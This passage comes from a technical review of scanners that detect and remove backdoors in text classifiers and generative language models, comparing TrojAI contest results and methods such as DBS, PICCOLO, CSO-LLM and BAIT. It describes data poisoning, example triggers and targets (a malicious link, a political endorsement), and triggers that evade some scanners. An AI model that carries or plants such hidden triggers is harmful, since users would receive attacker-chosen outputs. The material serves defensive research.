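| 8 (September 2021) | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 | 0.92 |
| 9 (January 2022) | All three | 210 | 420 | 420 | 0.92 |
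| 15 (August 2023) | Question answering | 120 | 240 | none | not listed |

Teams could study the training models, but the test models stayed on NIST's computers. Each team submitted a program, which NIST ran without internet access. Because teams could submit repeatedly, they could tune a program to the test models, so NIST used the holdout models to check for this.

ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The organisers originally ranked teams by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams then spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for example by avoiding values close to 0 or 1, so the organisers switched to ROC-AUC. It doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it fairer for comparing detectors. But a defender still has to choose a threshold, and can choose a bad one even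 when the detector's ROC-AUC is high.

The triggers were characters, words and short phrases inserted into the text. Some phrases were random words and others were common idioms. The organisers didn't test triggers that change the whole text, such as a writing style, so these scores apply only to inserted triggers.

Round 5 was also easier than it looks because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many of the same triggers appeared in the training and test models, so a detector could do well by learning to recognise them. PICCOLO came first in rounds 6 and 7 but not in round 5. Indiana University's team scored 0.95 in round 5 and only 0.79 in round 6, while the Purdue University team that developed PICCOLO and DBS scored 0.94 in both. Indiana's score may have dropped because of the shared triggers in round 5 or because round 6 had far fewer training models.

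### How the scanners compared

Shen and colleagues compared DBS with five other methods on models from rounds 6 to 8. One of the five, Adversarial Semantic Collisions (ASC), originally produced unrelated texts that a model scores as similar. It optimizes softmax blends, then picks real tokens with a beam search. The table gives each method's accuracy on the test models and average time per model in seconds.

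| Method | Sentiment | Entity recognition | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 0.954 (202 s) | 0.916 (599 s) | 0.905 (532 s) |
| UAT | 0.854 (251 s) | 0.897 (718 s) | 0.783 (613 s) |
| ASC | 0.842 (285 s) | 0.692 (789 s) | 0.726 (702 s) |
| ASCC | 0.766 (209 s) | 0.686 (640 s) | 0.695 (563 s) |
| Genetic search | 0.798 (1,736 s) | 0.638 (3,720 s) | 0.667 (4,310 s) |
| T-Miner | 0.520 (3,076 s) | not run | not run |

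The preprint and the published version both give the total number of models as 1,584 in the introduction and 1,548 in the results. If the counts for each task are right, the total is 1,548, made up of 528 models for sentiment, 540 for entity recognition and 480 for question answering, including training models. Both versions also mention 548 sentiment models from round 5, which is probably a mistake for 528 from round 6. Shen and colleagues ran genetic search and T-Miner on only some of the models because these methods were too slow to run on all of them, so the scores for both methods are less precise and not strictly comparable with the others.

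DBS beat UAT by a large margin on two of the tasks, correctly classifying roughly 48 more of the 480 sentiment models and 44 more of the 360 question-answering models. For entity recognition, the difference was only about seven of 360 models, which could be chance. UAT also ran with $k=1$, which probably lowered its accuracy. For sentiment, the paper doesn't make clear whether UAT, like DBS, had a clean model to help it avoid sentiment words.

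Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored. Most came from rounds 5 to 7, and the rest had triggers based on sentence structure or paraphrasing. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 for their adapted version of GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracies in the table.

Mostly the same researchers wrote both papers, and they adapted the rival methods themselves. The contest results are a useful check on their comparisons because each team submitted its own best program and NIST ran them all. Purdue had the highest inversion score in each of rounds 6 to 9, so its methods seem to have been better than the alternatives at the time.

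### Searching without token gradients

Genetic search starts with a population of random token sequences and measures each one's ASR. It keeps those with the highest ASR, alters them at random to produce the next generation, and repeats. Shen and colleagues used a population of 300 for ten generations, or about 3,000 sequences per search. Genetic search did better than ASCC on the sentiment models, which is surprising because it tried only a tiny fraction of all possible ten-token sequences.

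One weakness of ASR is that it is a coarse signal for guiding the search. With 20 sentences, it can take only 21 values. A token that raises the target's probability from 1% to 40% on every sentence may be part of the trigger, but its ASR is zero, the same as that of a token that does nothing. The inversion loss would differ between the two tokens.

T-Miner trains a second network, a generator, to change random word sequences as little as possible while making the suspect model give them the target label. It then collects the few hundred words the generator adds most often and tests whether any has a high attack success rate (ASR). The method needs no clean sentences, so a defender who has only the model can use it.

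On transformers, though, T-Miner was hardly better than guessing. Liu and colleagues tested it on 326 backdoored models from round 5 whose triggers contained words of several tokens, and it failed to generate the trigger for 283 of them. PICCOLO detected 220 of those 283 models. Liu and colleagues argue that a generator's training data would have to cover the range of possible triggers, which is very hard to arrange. T-Miner is also slow because it trains a new generator for every model it scans.

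### Trigger inversion against weight analysis

The other main approach in TrojAI was weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model on any text. One version in the final report selects the 1,000 weights that best separate known clean models from known backdoored ones, then trains a simple classifier on them.

In round 15, this method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on question-answering models, compared with 0.99 for the best other detector. Subtracting the weights of a clean reference model raised its score from 0.90 to 0.97. In one of the image rounds, however, variants of the method scored between 0.51 and 0.56, while trigger inversion scored 0.93.

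Reese and colleagues conclude that inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the contests, especially as models grew. Weight analysis is much faster, but it works best on smaller models and when the defender has a set of reference models. It also suits models fine-tuned from a known original, because the changes stand out. Inversion did better on models trained from scratch, whose weights differ widely even when they are clean.

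Weight analysis requires other models to learn from, which is a serious limitation for somebody who has downloaded just one. Inversion also requires them, to set the threshold, but DBS used only 12 for sentiment, while the weight classifier in round 15 had 120 available for training. Inversion also produces a sequence that anyone can test on the model, while weight analysis produces only a score. But inversion takes much more computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It can also run into problems when several triggers have the same target.

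One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis to screen models and inversion to check the ones it flags. Suppose both methods have PICCOLO's error rates and their mistakes are independent. In the example with 10,000 models, the second test would cut false alarms from about 740 to about 56, but it would also reduce the number of backdoored models caught from 89 to 79. The gain would be smaller if both methods tended to flag the same clean models.

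### Removing the backdoor by retraining

A defender who has found a working trigger can use it to train the backdoor out of the model. With $\hat t$ as the trigger and $\hat y$ as the target that the search found, Shen and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D'}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\hat t),\hat y\big)\Big].$$

The first term preserves accuracy on clean text, and the second pushes the model away from the target when the trigger is present. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it even if accuracy on clean text suffers. The recipe in the paper's appendix avoids this problem. It takes 10% of the training data, inserts the found trigger into a fifth of those texts, and trains the model to give the correct labels for all of them.

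Shen and colleagues tried this on 20 backdoored models of each kind:

| Backdoor | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.980 | 0.051 | 0.909 | 0.892 |
| Entity recognition | 0.957 | 0.032 | 0.978 | 0.959 |
| Question answering | 0.998 | 0.091 | 0.727 | 0.720 |
| Sentence structure | 0.978 | 0.095 | 0.901 | 0.899 |
| Synonym pattern | 0.958 | 0.072 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
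| Complete phrase only | 0.922 | 0.256 | 0.912 | 0.907 |

The sentiment models still misclassified about 11% of clean texts after retraining, so an ASR of 5.1% may be little more than ordinary error. The method even worked when the trigger was a sentence structure, which no ten-token sequence can reproduce.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the triggers DBS found, because the paper doesn't compare the results with retraining on the same data without a trigger. The retraining also needs far more data than the scan. It uses 10% of the model's training set, which isn't available to somebody who has downloaded the model and has only 20 sentences per class.

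*BadLLM-TG*, from March 2026, requires even more. The defender needs the whole poisoned training set, though not knowledge of which examples are poisoned. The method first trains a model on this data and records how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. It takes the most common label among the most variable 5% of examples to be the target. It then gives examples with that label to a large language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, which generates a possible trigger pattern. The method tests the pattern on texts with other labels and gives the language model the victim model's loss as feedback. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but only the language model's prompt changes, not its weights. The method then retrains the victim on texts with the generated triggers and correct labels.

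The language model found "cf" in the paper's example after reading a poisoned review that contained it, so the example gives little evidence of whether it could find a trigger from the suspect model alone. The experiments also used a poisoning rate of at least 10%, which makes the pattern much easier to spot than in Dai and Chen's attack, which used 1%.

When used to remove backdoors, *BadLLM-TG* cut average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3% across three datasets and four attacks, compared with 28.0% for the next best defence. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, but for a sentence-structure trigger in film reviews it fell from 90.6% to 70.3%. Against rare-word triggers, a simple filter that deletes words that make a sentence less natural left a lower ASR than *BadLLM-TG* on two of the three datasets.

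TrojAI scored removal by fidelity, which is the proportional fall in ASR multiplied by the share of clean accuracy that remains. DBS's sentiment result works out at 0.93 and *BadLLM-TG*'s results average 0.82. Removal was much harder in the programme's chatbot round, where the best score on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce was 0.52. They consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that none of the backdoor remains.

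## Words that flip clean models too

A threshold on loss or attack success rate (ASR) can separate clean models from backdoored ones only if clean models rarely have short sequences that work as well as planted triggers. In 2019, researchers found such a sequence, "zoning tapping fiennes", in an ordinary classifier. Researchers using stronger searches have since found one in all 14 clean text classifiers in one group.

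### Universal triggers in models nobody poisoned

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded ten film-review classifiers and four news classifiers from a public repository. They ran PICCOLO and DBS on them with randomly chosen target labels and 40 or 80 sample texts, then measured each trigger's ASR on the whole test set. Every model had a trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%.

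Some triggers were much shorter. A single word reached 84.8% on one film-review model, four words exceeded 94% on three others, and two to six words exceeded 90% on the news models. In one example, the word "tomatoes" made a model classify about 90% of positive reviews as negative. PICCOLO flags a model if one word or pair has an ASR above 90%, so a clean model like this one is close to being falsely flagged.

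Each of the 14 models had at least one sequence of ten words or fewer that moved at least 80% of inputs to a single target. Finding such a sequence therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

Tao and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural backdoors" and consider them as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. That makes sense for somebody who runs a spam filter, since a spammer can use any word that gets spam through, whether or not it was planted. The same defence can work on both. In *Securing Code Understanding*, retraining a clean defect-detection model cut the average ASR of its natural triggers from 68.1% to 1.2%, with no loss of accuracy. But for somebody checking whether a supplier tampered with a model, a natural trigger is a false alarm.

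By definition, a natural backdoor's trigger must not change how a person would classify the text. The researchers enforced this only by limiting the number of words in the trigger, which doesn't exclude words that express the target label. One of their triggers for "positive" was "compelling refreshing refreshing". Some of the high success rates may therefore come from words that ought to affect the label.

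### Fitting words and learned shortcuts

Reviews that contain "masterpiece" are usually positive, so a classifier is more accurate if it uses the word as evidence. A few such words added to a hostile review can outweigh the rest of the text, even when the classifier was trained normally.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut, a link between a word and a label that holds in the training data but has little to do with the word's meaning. "Tomatoes" may be an example, perhaps because reviewers mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, but Tao and colleagues didn't trace the cause. They studied causes only in image models, where triggers found on three classifiers usually had an ASR above 70% on others trained on the same data. In a follow-up, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues trained three image classifiers on random 80% samples of one dataset. Triggers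 found on one worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. This suggests the weaknesses aren't accidents of a single training run, although any two of these samples would share most of their images.

*Securing Code Understanding* has more direct evidence from models that read program code. For a clean code-search model, the researchers looked for a variable name that would move a piece of code up the results for queries containing "file". The name they found combined the tokens "align", "FN", "loads", "sam" and "filename". In the training data, the link between "filename" and "file" was 6.5 standard deviations stronger than the average token's. With the full trigger, the code appeared on average 31% of the way down the results. Without "filename", it appeared 41% of the way down. Removing one of the other tokens generally made less difference.

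This is good evidence that the trigger depends on a link in the training data, but the link isn't clearly a shortcut, since a variable called "filename" is a sensible clue that the code handles files. The most strongly linked tokens did only slightly better than random ones when used without the rest of an optimized trigger, so the search does more than list class words.

The natural triggers in this study were weaker than planted ones. On three clean models that find faulty code, their ASR ranged from 2.8% to 73.8%, while planted triggers reached nearly 100% on backdoored versions. Natural triggers also changed the models' internal features less. These features are the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output. In the last layer of one model, planted triggers moved the features by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural triggers. A defender may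 therefore learn something from how a sequence changes the features, as well as from whether it changes the label.

### Why "seriously" ranks 830th

*CSO-LLM* shows how ordinary class words can hide a planted trigger. The researchers trained a copy of FLAN-T5-small, a small Google language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They planted a backdoor by adding "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative reviews in the training data and labelling these positive. The phrase ranked only 1,892nd among three-token sequences. The backdoored model's accuracy on normal reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean copy.

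They then appended each of about 30,000 tokens to reviews and calculated a score for each target label $t$:

$$M_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x\ \text{not in class}\ t}\big[p(\text{own label of }x\mid x\oplus z)-p(t\mid x\oplus z)\big].$$

The score is near 1 if the model remains sure of the original label and near −1 if it becomes sure of the target, so lower scores mean stronger tokens. These are the results for the target "positive":

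| Rank | Backdoored model | $M$ | Clean model | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective | 0.241 | loves | 0.306 |
| 2 | eficient | 0.362 | begeistert | 0.327 |
| 3 | adept | 0.371 | masterpiece | 0.355 |
| 4 | Handy | 0.405 | rivet | 0.366 |
| 5 | MUST | 0.422 | Delicious | 0.367 |
| 830 | seriously | 0.798 | | |

With two labels, a score of 0.241 means that "Effective" raises the average probability of "positive" to about 38%. "Seriously" raises it to only about 10%, while the full planted phrase raises it to over 99%. The model has learned to respond mainly to the whole phrase, so the individual words in it don't stand out.

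This is a serious problem for a search that builds a phrase one token at a time. The search in *CSO-LLM* keeps 20 candidates at each length, so it would drop "seriously" immediately. Keeping 830 candidates would mean testing about 50 million two-token sequences on a batch of reviews at the next step, instead of 1.2 million.

The score is no better at detecting the backdoor. The strongest token for "negative" in the backdoored model is "bland", at 0.064, so choosing the label with the lowest score would give the wrong target. Comparing the two labels' best scores doesn't help either, because the gap is smaller in the backdoored model (0.177) than in the clean one (0.222).

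### Why a blacklist fails

A defender can exclude words that naturally suit the target, as Wallace and colleagues did by hand and DBS does with a clean model. A defender who has only the suspect model could give it each token alone and exclude those it labels positive with high confidence. But a probability cut-off low enough to remove most words of praise would probably remove part of the trigger too, because poisoning has also affected the model's response to "seriously", which it labels positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

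Excluding a fixed number of tokens doesn't work either. "Seriously" ranks 521st by this probability, so a blacklist that omits it can contain at most 520 tokens. Since 829 tokens have a better $M$ than "seriously", at least 309 would still rank ahead of it. A search that keeps 20 candidates would miss it at any cut-off.

A list from outside the model has other gaps. An English list of praise words would miss the German "begeistert" ("enthusiastic") and the Romanian "eficient" ("efficient"). Many classification tasks have no ready-made list.

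In BABI, the September 2025 forerunner of *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues instead made a list with the original FLAN-T5, before fine-tuning it for their own task. The length of the list depended heavily on the probability cut-off. It contained 1,789 positive tokens at 0.85 and 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary, at 0.65. At the cut-off they used, 0.8, the list still missed some foreign words of praise. This approach also requires an original model that the defender trusts.

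### Penalizing the target's own features

Both text methods add a penalty for resembling the target class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, developed the image version, which *CSO-LLM* extends. They reason that a search can reach any label through the ordinary features of its class, but can also reach the backdoor's target label through the trigger. Penalizing the ordinary features should therefore make the backdoor's target stand out from the other labels.

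They prove this for a linear classifier that scores an input $v$ for class $k$ as $w_k^\top v$. They assume that $w_k$ is a weighted sum of the class's training examples. The search looks for the highest-scoring input of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the clean examples of the class. If the class has no backdoor, every such input scores zero. If it is the backdoor's target, $w_k$ also includes a poisoned example, and the part of that example perpendicular to the clean ones gives a positive score.

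The proof requires the poisoned example to contain something that no combination of the target's clean examples can produce. A trigger made of the target's features could violate this condition. Real networks also aren't linear, and a defender has only a few examples, so the practical methods discourage ordinary features instead of forbidding them.

For text, *CSO-LLM* compares two directions in the features of one internal layer. One is the direction in which the candidate $z$ moves the features of a review $x$ from another class. The other runs from that review to a genuine target-class review $x'$. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between them:

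$$C_t(z)=\operatorname*{average}_{x,\,x'}\ \cos\big(\phi(x\oplus z)-\phi(x),\ \phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ gives the features. The cosine is 1 if the candidate moves the review straight towards genuine positive reviews, 0 if it moves it at right angles, and −1 if it moves it directly away. The search then minimizes $J=M+50C$:

| Token | $M$ | $C$ | $J$ | Rank by $M$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
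| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.1 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.3 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

"Seriously" is now well within the top 20, and the strongest praise words have dropped far down the list. At least one of the published ranks must be wrong, because "infectious" has a worse $J$ than "MUST" but a better rank. The gap between "seriously" and the praise words is much too large for this error to affect the comparison.

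The penalty almost entirely determines the ranking, because $M$ can vary by at most 2 and a change of only 0.04 in $C$ has the same effect on $J$. For "seriously" to rank second, at most one other token can have a $C$ below about 0.095, so nearly every token in the vocabulary must move the features at least slightly towards positive reviews. This is surprising, since with such a strong penalty one might expect useless tokens with a small $C$ to fill the top of the list. It isn't obvious why this happens, or that it would happen in every model.

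### From ten models to several hundred

BABI used a simpler penalty that measured how closely the features of the candidate alone resembled those of genuine target-class reviews. Li and colleagues tested it on five clean and five poisoned copies of FLAN-T5-small, again with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger. For three of the poisoned copies, they added the trigger to negative reviews and changed the labels. For the other two, they added it to reviews that were already positive, a method called clean-label poisoning.

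"Seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The paper lists three-token results for two of them, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in the other. Where the phrase ranked first, "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" came next, so even a successful search may leave some doubt about the exact wording. A plot of two detection scores also separated the backdoored models perfectly from the clean ones, but this is weak evidence because Li and colleagues didn't set a threshold in advance.

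*CSO-LLM* has a much larger test. It covers FLAN-T5 and Qwen3 models in two sizes each, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on film reviews and a seven-topic question dataset. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare fragment "mb", planted with changed or unchanged labels and, for some models, at two poisoning rates. There were ten backdoored models for each setting and ten clean models for each combination of model and dataset. These are the totals, counting a detection only if the method also named the right target:

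| Method | Backdoored models detected (of 480) | Clean models flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching real tokens | 448 | 5 |
| CSO, searching free embeddings | 412 | 10 |
| PICCOLO | 239 | 8 |
| DBS | 164 | 54 |
| Token search without the penalty | 14 | 76 |

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same search without the penalty $C$. This search finds strong class words in almost every model and flags nearly all the clean ones. PICCOLO detected 70% of the backdoored models on film reviews but only 22% on the seven-topic task.

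The token search also recovered most of the planted text. It found 659 of the 720 tokens in the "Tell me seriously" triggers and "mb" in 235 of 240 models. Without the penalty, it found 112 of the phrase tokens and "mb" in 158 models, while UAT found 108 of the tokens and "mb" in 77 models. The figures for the search without the penalty may contain copying mistakes, since they are identical for three different combinations of model and dataset.

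Recovery was probably easier in this test than it would be in practice. On one set of models, the search without the penalty recovered "mb" every time but never identified the right target, so the researchers seem to have measured recovery with the true target already known.

The defender has to choose the internal layer and the weight on $C$, which was 30 in these tests. *CSO-LLM* does this by making 20 copies of the suspect model, training half on clean data and planting the trigger "nb cf" in the other half. It then picks the settings that best identify the copies with the trigger, so it doesn't need the other clean models that most scanners use to set their thresholds. However, these tests can't show how well the method would find a new trigger. They used two short ones, "mb", which closely resembles "nb cf", and "Tell me seriously", which the researchers had already used to develop BABI.

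### Triggers made of praise

The penalty assumes that attackers avoid words typical of the target class. Li and colleagues argue that "magnificent" would make a poor trigger because it is easy to spot in a hostile review. They add that a model isn't really wrong to respond positively to the word.

*CSO-LLM* tests what happens if an attacker uses such words anyway. The researchers planted "magnificent" in ten Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters and "fabulous magnificent" in ten more. Both triggers had an ASR of 100%. The token search detected all ten models with "magnificent", and the free embedding search detected eight. Neither search detected any of the models with "fabulous magnificent".

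The researchers reply that this trigger is less precise. They tried 20 other words of praise, such as "outstanding", on the models with the two-word trigger. These words had a median ASR of 42% and a maximum of 73%, compared with 13% and 34% on models whose trigger was "Tell me seriously". Many other words of praise also activated the backdoor, so users could discover it if they noticed hostile reviews with positive labels.

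Average accuracy on normal reviews stayed above 90%, so a user running an ordinary accuracy test would not see the problem. If only software reads the text, an attacker may not care whether the trigger looks odd to a person.

The researchers also point to ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less natural. It removed both words of the trigger but lowered accuracy on clean text by 4%. The scanner would still wrongly pass the model as clean, so the defender would have to filter every text sent to a model that had passed the scan. ONION also doesn't catch "Tell me seriously", so a defender worried about both kinds of trigger would need both ONION and the scanner.

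## Generative models, where the target output is unknown

A classifier scanner can run one trigger search for each label. A chatbot or coding assistant has no labels, and its backdoor's target may be any piece of text, of a length the defender doesn't know. In *BAIT* (2025), which presents a scanner for such models, Shen and colleagues give the example of a planted political endorsement, "Micheal! He is the best". They count this as seven tokens in LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, sequences of that length, and trying them all would require a separate trigger search for each.

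### Why a known target would still be hard

Suppose the defender did know the target, $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$. The search would then look for the trigger $b$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b)=\sum_i\sum_{t=1}^{m}-\log P\big(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},\,x_i\oplus b\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are clean prompts. Shen and colleagues name three constraints that make this difficult. Two of them also apply to classifiers: the trigger has to consist of real tokens, and it has to work on every prompt. (Most automated jailbreaks, which make a chatbot break its safety rules, only have to work on one.) The third is that the trigger has to force many output tokens at once, each of which is a separate objective.

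With so many objectives, errors build up quickly. If a trigger gives each of seven target tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole target appears only 48% of the time. One wrong token early in the answer can also make the rest differ from the target.

### Optimizing the trigger and target together

Shen and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and target in a single search. They reasoned that a planted trigger makes the model give the same answer to unrelated prompts, so a search could look for agreement without knowing what the answer is. The search builds the target one token at a time:

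1. Insert a candidate trigger into every clean prompt, and adjust it until the model's next-token probabilities are as similar as possible across the prompts.
2. Take the token with the highest total probability as the next target token, and append it to every prompt.
3. Adjust the trigger again so that the prompts agree on the following token, while it still produces the target tokens already chosen.
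4. Repeat until the target reaches its maximum length.

The search measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It never revises a target token, so a wrong first token affects every later phase. Agreement is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean chatbot will answer unrelated questions identically if the inserted text tells it to reply only with "OK".

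They tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty. GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS each ran for ten phases of 100 iterations. The oscillating losses described in the DBS section ended at about 4.5, while the planted trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

Some of the jumps in loss occur because the objective gains a term at the start of each phase. PEZ's two largest peaks, at iterations 200 and 500, fall exactly on these boundaries. But the high final losses show that the searches didn't recover afterwards. Shen and colleagues suggest that each added term makes the loss surface more rugged, so the gradient no longer gives a useful direction.

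### Searching for the target instead

BAIT searches only for the target output, not the trigger. A generative model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those in its own answer. Training on poisoned examples therefore teaches it to produce the target after the trigger, and also to continue the target once it has begun. If a defender supplies the first target token, the model may produce the rest without the trigger.

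In one of the paper's examples, the planted target is "Click <malicious_url> for more information". If the defender appends "Click" to requests about national parks, children's meals and the news, a backdoored model gives the same link every time, while a clean model continues each request differently.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the target output. It appends the token to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities over them, and extends the sequence by up to 20 tokens. The sequence's Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first. BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. For LLaMA2, it follows 32,000 starting tokens instead of searching 32,000⁷ possible seven-token targets.

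Always choosing the next token with the highest average probability can fail because an average over 20 prompts is noisy. One model's planted target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so the search chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". The average for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20 prompts and settled at 0.68 with 300 or more.

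BAIT uses the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates, to decide how carefully to search:

- Below 0.5, it takes the most probable token.
- Between 0.5 and 1, it tries each of the top five tokens and keeps the one that leads to the most confident next step.
- Above 1, it abandons the sequence.

In the kidnapping example, the best continuation of "We are" has a probability of only 0.17, while "We have" leads to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99. Looking one step ahead therefore puts the search back on the right path. (The paper gives an entropy of 0.65 after "We", which is too low for the probabilities it reports. With natural logarithms, the entropy would be at least 1.7 and the rule would have abandoned the target, so anyone reusing these thresholds should check how the code calculates it.)

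On ten models, always taking the top token gave a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Checking the top five tokens at every step raised it to 1.00 but took 3,076 seconds per model. The entropy rule also reached 1.00 but took only 538 seconds, mainly because it abandons most starting tokens early.

### The bound and what it assumes

Shen and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on $Q(t)$, the average probability of target token $t$ after the earlier target tokens, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger:

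$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of poisoned training examples, $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the probability of the correct answer on clean examples, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The denominator compares two explanations for an answer that starts like the target: the example is poisoned, or a clean answer happens to start with the same token. If the second is very unlikely, the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which is near 1 for a strong backdoor. With $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and a ten-token target, the bound for LLaMA3-8B falls from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

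The derivation assumes that the trigger and target appear only in poisoned examples and that the model is about equally confident at every step. Measurements on four backdoored models roughly support the second assumption. The derivation also treats all wrong first tokens as equally likely, which is unrealistic because ordinary answers start with "We" far more often than with a rare fragment. If 1% of clean answers began with the target's first token, the bound at the second token would fall from 0.94 to 0.46. This may be why the search had trouble just after "We" but not after "We have kidnapped".

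A bigger problem is that the derivation treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, although the model receives the prompt as input. A model could learn to continue the target only when the trigger is present. The bound therefore describes models that stop relying on the trigger once the target has begun, but it doesn't prove that every backdoored model behaves this way. In tests on four models, the measured probabilities closely matched the formula for the three strongest backdoors and diverged somewhat for the weakest.

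### Results on 153 models

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 150 open models and three closed ones from OpenAI. They compared it with five token searches on 122 of the open models, giving each search the joint objective and 1,000 iterations. The overall scores are averages across eight groups of models.

| Method | ROC-AUC, all 122 models | ROC-AUC, 12 TrojAI models | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
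| BAIT | 0.98 | 1.00 | 794 |
| DBS | 0.64 | 0.67 | 1,135 |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 0.58 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 0.67 | 895 |

The five searches averaged about 0.61, and on some groups several of them flagged every model, clean or not. These results don't isolate the effect of the unknown target, because most of the backdoored models needed two trigger sentences, one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and one in the user's message, while the searches looked for a ten-token trigger. The TrojAI models are a fairer test because each trigger was a single sentence. The searches still scored only 0.58 to 0.67 on them.

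BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a group of 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, from about 290 seconds for LLaMA2-7B to 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For the OpenAI models, it had access to only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but it flagged all three backdoored models and recovered two of the targets exactly.

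BAIT came first in TrojAI's round 19, for generative models, with a perfect ROC-AUC. According to NIST's page for the round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the test set had only 12 models, all based on LLaMA2-7B. Half were backdoored, with fixed phrases as triggers and targets. Reese and colleagues report that four teams had perfect scores, so the round can't be used to rank their methods.

The round also admitted only backdoors with an ASR above 95%. Reese and colleagues later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. BAIT's bound also weakens for weaker backdoors, falling to 0.47 at the last token of a ten-token target with $\alpha=0.5$.

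Bullwinkel and colleagues independently tested BAIT on models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of a group of small Qwen models. It didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, which were from the Gemma family. They also found that BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge whether the string looked suspicious.

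A high Q-score doesn't show that somebody planted the text, because clean models also complete stock phrases and famous quotations very predictably. Classifier scanners have the same problem with natural triggers. A defender can at least read a recovered target, and a malicious link is much easier to interpret than a trigger like "zoning tapping fiennes". But a harmless-looking target, such as a recommendation for a particular product, might pass unnoticed.

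### Paraphrased and variable targets

BAIT needs the model's output probabilities, which many online services don't provide. It also assumes that the trigger always produces the same text. Shen and colleagues relaxed this assumption by testing targets with one meaning but several wordings. They had ChatGPT rephrase the endorsement of "Micheal" and trained four LLaMA2-7B models on 10 or 20 versions. They counted the backdoor as successful if the answer contained both the name and a compliment.

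| Poisoned share of training data | Wordings | Backdoor success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 |

BAIT missed both models with 10% poisoning and caught both with 20%. Shen and colleagues argue that the missed backdoors are less harmful because they work only about half the time, but propaganda or a malicious command may only have to appear once to do harm. The best sequence for each missed model was still a sentence praising the candidate, so a person who read the results could have found the backdoor even though the score didn't pass the threshold.

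Many backdoors produce outputs that share no common wording. A trigger that switches off a chatbot's safety training produces a different harmful answer to each request, and the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that BAIT doesn't apply to such triggers. BAIT also doesn't suit a trigger that makes a coding assistant write insecure programs, because the code depends on the task.

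### From a target back to a trigger

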